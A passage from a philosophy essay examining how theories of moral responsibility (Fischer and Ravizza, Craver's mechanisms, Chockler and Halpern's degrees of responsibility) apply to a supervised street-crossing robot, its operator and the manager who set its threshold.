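Ginet also suggests that we could ask whether the *agent* was responsive, with all the dispositions he actually had at the time, and so avoid asking what belongs to a mechanism. For the robot, this would mean keeping the whole arrangement as it was that day, including the logger. Its presence does no harm, because it makes no difference to the crossing. Fischer is open to the idea but worries that the problem will return, because we would have to say which imagined changes leave the agent as he actually was.

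The sleeping operator shows that this worry is serious. If we hold fixed that he is asleep, no cyclist on the video could have made a difference, but if we hold fixed only his presence and let him wake up, the arrangement responds well to cyclists. Classifying the operator as a component or a non-component doesn't settle which of his states to hold fixed.

### Two meanings of "mechanism"

The tests apply only if Fischer and Ravizza's mechanisms have parts of the kind that Craver and his colleagues describe. They clearly do in one respect. Cyr and Tognazzini describe the mechanism as the process leading up to an action. A process that starts with reasons and ends with a choice has steps in between, such as remembering a promise or comparing two options, and an experimenter could in principle interfere with each one.

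Fischer and Ravizza, however, do not distinguish mechanisms by their steps. When Michael Bratman asked how they do distinguish them, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) answered in *Replies*, "We do not have a well worked-out theory of mechanism individuation." They rely on distinctions that seem natural, as Fischer does for omissions. They ask readers to check whether the two of them have been consistent, and to judge the theory by how well it handles hard cases.

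Bratman asked about Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists have secretly implanted a strong but not irresistible desire to be violent. She meets a friend for coffee and attacks him or her. She can still respond to reasons, since she would have held back if that had been the only way to prevent nuclear annihilation. Bratman thinks she is culpable for giving in. Fischer and Ravizza think she is not responsible, because reasoning that depends on implanted inputs differs in kind from ordinary practical reasoning.

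Craver's tests would not distinguish the two. If the implanted desire enters Judith's reasoning as anyone's desires do, the same steps lead from the desire to the blow, and the surgery is only an earlier cause. The two theories can therefore disagree about whether a mechanism is the same even when they agree about all of its parts. Suppose an intruder sets the robot's threshold to four seconds, the number the manager would have chosen. The planner, the clock and the motors then work exactly as they would have, and every test for components gives the same result. Someone who follows Fischer and Ravizza could still say that a different kind of mechanism produced the crossing, or at least that the firm had not made the mechanism its own.

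It is also unclear whether their mechanisms can extend into machines. In the argument Cyr and Tognazzini are answering, Yishai Cohen proposes that a mechanism's responsiveness depends only on the agent's intrinsic properties, meaning what the agent is like apart from any surroundings. His example is that being a mile from a post office makes no difference to it. Cyr and Tognazzini grant the principle for the sake of argument, but point out that one irrelevant feature of the surroundings doesn't show that all of them are irrelevant. Anyone who accepts the principle would have to reject Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's extension of guidance control, unless the machine counts as part of the agent.

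Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of consequences offers another way to place the robot. They distinguish the inner path that leads to a bodily movement from the outer path that leads from the movement to an event in the world. When the manager types in a threshold, her reasoning is on the inner path, and the planner and motors are on the outer one. Her control over the crossing then depends on whether her reasoning responded to reasons and whether the crossing depended on what she typed. This approach doesn't require treating the planner as part of anyone's reasoning, and we can use the tests for components to trace the outer path. It suits cases where someone sets up a device and leaves it to run, but is less suitable where an operator and a planner settle each crossing together.

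### Parts and kinds

The test for responsiveness is whether the mechanism would have made the robot wait if there had been a good reason to wait. But something is a component only with respect to a particular phenomenon. As the philosopher of science Marie Kaiser notes, we identify components by a single behaviour, whereas we identify the parts of an organism by all its characteristic behaviours. Knowing what contributed to the robot's crossing therefore does not establish what would have contributed to its waiting.

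An investigator could instead take the robot's capacity to cross or wait as the phenomenon. Her list would then include the software that halts the robot after a refusal, which she needs if she wants to know whether the operator could have prevented the crossing. It might also include the override that would have sent the robot across against the operator's wishes, because the override affects when the robot waits. This list is too long, whereas the list for the event is too short. To get the right one, somebody has to judge that the halting software is part of how the operator controls the robot and that the override interferes with his control.

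Mechanists do have an account of kinds of mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes *schemas*, abstract descriptions such as "DNA → RNA → protein" that scientists fill in with details. Two mechanisms could count as the same kind if they fit the same schema, but a schema can be more or less abstract. *In Response to Craver* (2016), a blog's summary of Craver's 2009 paper, compares this difficulty to the "generality problem" in the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. But we can describe the same process as vision, vision at dusk or vision at dusk through a dirty windscreen, and these differ in reliability. Craver likewise held that nothing in nature determines the right level between the most abstract description of a mechanism and the most detailed, so it depends on how we want to use the schema.

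The test for responsiveness fails if the mechanism is described in too much or too little detail. If the description includes every detail, no mechanism would ever be responsive, because a cyclist on the video would change the picture and therefore the kind of mechanism. If the description is only "a supervised robot decides whether to cross", an arrangement with a sleeping operator is the same kind as one with an alert operator. The sleeping operator's arrangement then counts as responsive because the alert operator would have made the robot wait.

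Another argument from neuroscience seems to give a firmer rule for where an investigator could split kinds, but it doesn't settle which splits matter. Craver, in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, reconstructs the reasoning that divides memory into declarative memory, for facts and events, and procedural memory, for skills. Either can fail without the other, so different mechanisms must realise them, and if instances of a natural kind have only one realiser, they are two kinds of memory. By this reasoning, release by a button press and release by the clock are also two kinds, because an engineer can block either one and leave the other working. That split seems right to anyone who cares about human control. But an engineer can also disable the camera and leave the lidar working, and the difference between crossing on a camera report and crossing on a lidar report often doesn't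 matter morally.

Counting two arrangements as the same kind if they respond to the same reasons would defeat the purpose of the test, because we would have to know what a mechanism responds to before we could identify it.

Settling the kind of mechanism would still leave a gap, as Todd and Tognazzini show with the example of Tony, who slaps an acquaintance to amuse his friend. Tony can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but not this acquaintance's. His mechanism seems to meet both conditions, although he could not have recognised the reason that applied. If we reply that it fails them because his pattern of recognition makes no sense, it follows that he is not responsible for slapping other people either, even though he does recognise their pain as a reason.

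The robot's sensors may have the same kind of blind spot. They might register lorries, pedestrians and most cyclists, but not a cyclist on a thin frame at dusk. The robot could then pass a general test of responsiveness even though it could not respond to the one fact that mattered. Todd and Tognazzini think an adequate account must at least require the ability to recognise the actual reason. Engineers can check directly whether the robot has this ability by recreating the scene, and they can use their knowledge of the mechanism's components to decide what to include in the test.

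### Parts that are not responsible, and people who are not parts

Being a component is not enough for responsibility, since the camera is a component of the crossing but isn't responsible. Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition excludes the camera, which has no view of itself. The planner is a slightly harder case, because Fischer has since said he would consider dropping the requirement that people see themselves as fair targets of moral reactions. His reason is Alfred Mele's example of Phil, who has come to believe that nobody is morally responsible. Phil therefore doesn't see himself as a fair target, yet he seems as responsible as anyone else.

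Without that requirement, the condition is that one has a well-founded view of oneself as making a difference. A planner that predicts how other road users will react to its moves has something a little like this view. Anyone who wants to exclude the planner then has to explain how predicting one's effects differs from seeing oneself as their source, and the tests for components don't bear on that question.

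Being a component is not necessary for responsibility either. Fischer and Ravizza argue from cases in which two people are equally out of control but only one is responsible, because of how he got into that state. Similarly, two operators might be asleep in the same way, one because he stayed up gambling and the other because a pharmacist gave him the wrong pills. The planner, the clock and the motors do the same things in both cases, so the crossing has the same components, and no fact about them can explain why we blame only the gambler.

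Bratman objected that such examples show only that history sometimes matters to responsibility, not that it always does. Fischer and Ravizza concede that the examples are not decisive, but think it would be odd if history mattered only when a mechanism is unresponsive. For the robot case, it is enough that history matters when a mechanism is unresponsive, because the robot is unresponsive to cyclists when its operator is asleep and its sensor misses them.

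Fischer and Ravizza's reply to Mele also suggests how to treat the sleeping operator, whose silence was not an action. Betty fails to mow the lawn by nine o'clock because she is still asleep. They would be inclined to treat her lying still as a consequence of something she did earlier, such as setting the alarm for half past nine. Similarly, the operator's silence may be a consequence of his decision to come to work without sleep, or of the manager's decision to give him two night shifts in a row.

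Responsibility can be traced to the manager in a similar way. The planner applied her threshold to data that represented the road as empty, so it could not respond to the cyclist. But she could have responded to reports of near misses when she chose the threshold months earlier. If she was in a position to understand that a lower threshold would endanger cyclists, responsibility for the injury can trace back to her choice. She helped cause the mechanism to be the way it was, but she was not part of it. The tests for components can still rule out this tracing. If a failed update had left the planner using the factory setting, her choice, however careless, would have had no influence on the crossing.

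The operator's responsibility need not reduce the manager's. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues that one person can be fully blameworthy for what another freely does, though not necessarily the only one to blame. It is enough that the first person intentionally creates the conditions for the action in a way that causes it. Suppose the manager deliberately sends operators so many requests that they approve crossings without looking. On Blomberg's view, the manager could be fully to blame for an approval that an operator freely gave. A report that named the operator as a component and left out the manager could therefore mislead readers about who is to blame, even if it described the crossing accurately.

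### Whether the moral question decides the answer

Another objection is that the argument is circular. The manager counts as a component only if the phenomenon is the firm's practice of authorising crossings, so an investigator who suspects her can choose that phenomenon and then cite her status as a component as evidence that she had control.

The reply that interests determine the question but not the answer also applies to moral interests. Someone may study how the firm authorises crossings to find out whom to blame, and the experiments can still contradict her expectations. She may find that engineers had fixed the threshold in advance and that the manager's signature was a formality. Changing the manager's decision would then have changed nothing, so the manager would not be a component of the practice that he or she was supposed to run. The reply fails if the phenomenon is described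 as "the manager's authorisation of crossings", because that description already includes the manager.

The reply is weaker when the dispute is about kinds of mechanism. No experiment can show whether an operator who glances at the video for half a second uses the same kind of mechanism as one who studies it. If the investigator decides by asking which operator seems more to blame, the test for responsiveness will only reproduce her initial judgement. Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of Judith is open to this charge. It is hard to see any reason to count her reasoning as a different kind, other than the conviction that she is not responsible.

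Their defence is that the same distinction, between ordinary and manipulated reasoning, also explains Frankfurt's examples. Fischer likens the method to John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which we adjust our principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. This is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it is less useful to a court with one case to decide. A regulator could reduce the problem by defining the kinds in advance, for example by ruling that a press within a second of the request counts as the same kind of release as a timeout.

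### Degrees of causal responsibility

In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of responsibility that doesn't require a boundary around a mechanism. A cause's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes to other things needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a politician wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before the result depended on any one supporter's vote, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each supporter's degree is 1.

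The robot's equations allow the same calculation. The manager's row assumes that a stricter threshold would have kept the robot at the kerb. A dash means the item was absent or the question doesn't apply.

| Cause | Operator presses, no timeout rule | Operator presses, timeout rule in force | Operator silent, timeout rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's proposal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Camera or lidar (one of them) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
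| Manager's threshold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Operator's press | 1 | 1/2 | – |
| Timeout rule | – | 1/2 | 1 |
| Operator's failure to refuse | – | – | 1 |
| Log | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the rule is in force and the operator presses, the crossing would depend on his press if one other thing, the rule, were different, so his degree of responsibility is 1/2. The measure applies to the manager, who acted months earlier, as easily as to the planner. It also covers the sleeping operator's failure to refuse, which the tests for components could not easily handle.

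The results still depend on which variables the investigator chooses, though she no longer has to choose a boundary. If the clock's running out has its own variable, that variable is 0 when the operator presses in time. We can then make the crossing depend on his press just by holding the clock variable at its actual value, which doesn't count as a change. The press then has a degree of 1 and the rule has a degree of 0. Anyone left out of the equations gets no degree.

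A share of causal responsibility is also not a share of blame. Fischer and Ravizza discuss "two-path" cases, in which a person brings something about by one path while another path leads to the same result. They hold that the first path can make the person responsible, whatever is wrong with the second. In one of their examples, Sam shoots a mayor who would have died at about that time anyway. Fischer holds Sam responsible for the death. Ginet holds him responsible only for its happening as a result of his action, but considers him just as reprehensible as if there had been no other cause. It would be strange to halve Sam's guilt, and equally strange to halve the operator's because the firm had switched on a timeout rule he may not have known about.

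Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility he should have expected, given what he thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Using the figures in the table, an operator who presses "go" while thinking it equally likely that the timeout rule is on or off has a degree of blame of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

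This accounts for what people know but not for whether they could respond to reasons. If there is no timeout rule, an operator who presses "go" under the influence of a powerful drug has the same degree of responsibility as one who presses it out of impatience, because the crossing depends on the press equally in both cases. To tell them apart, we have to ask what each would have done if he had seen the cyclist, and decide whether to imagine the first man with the drug or without it.
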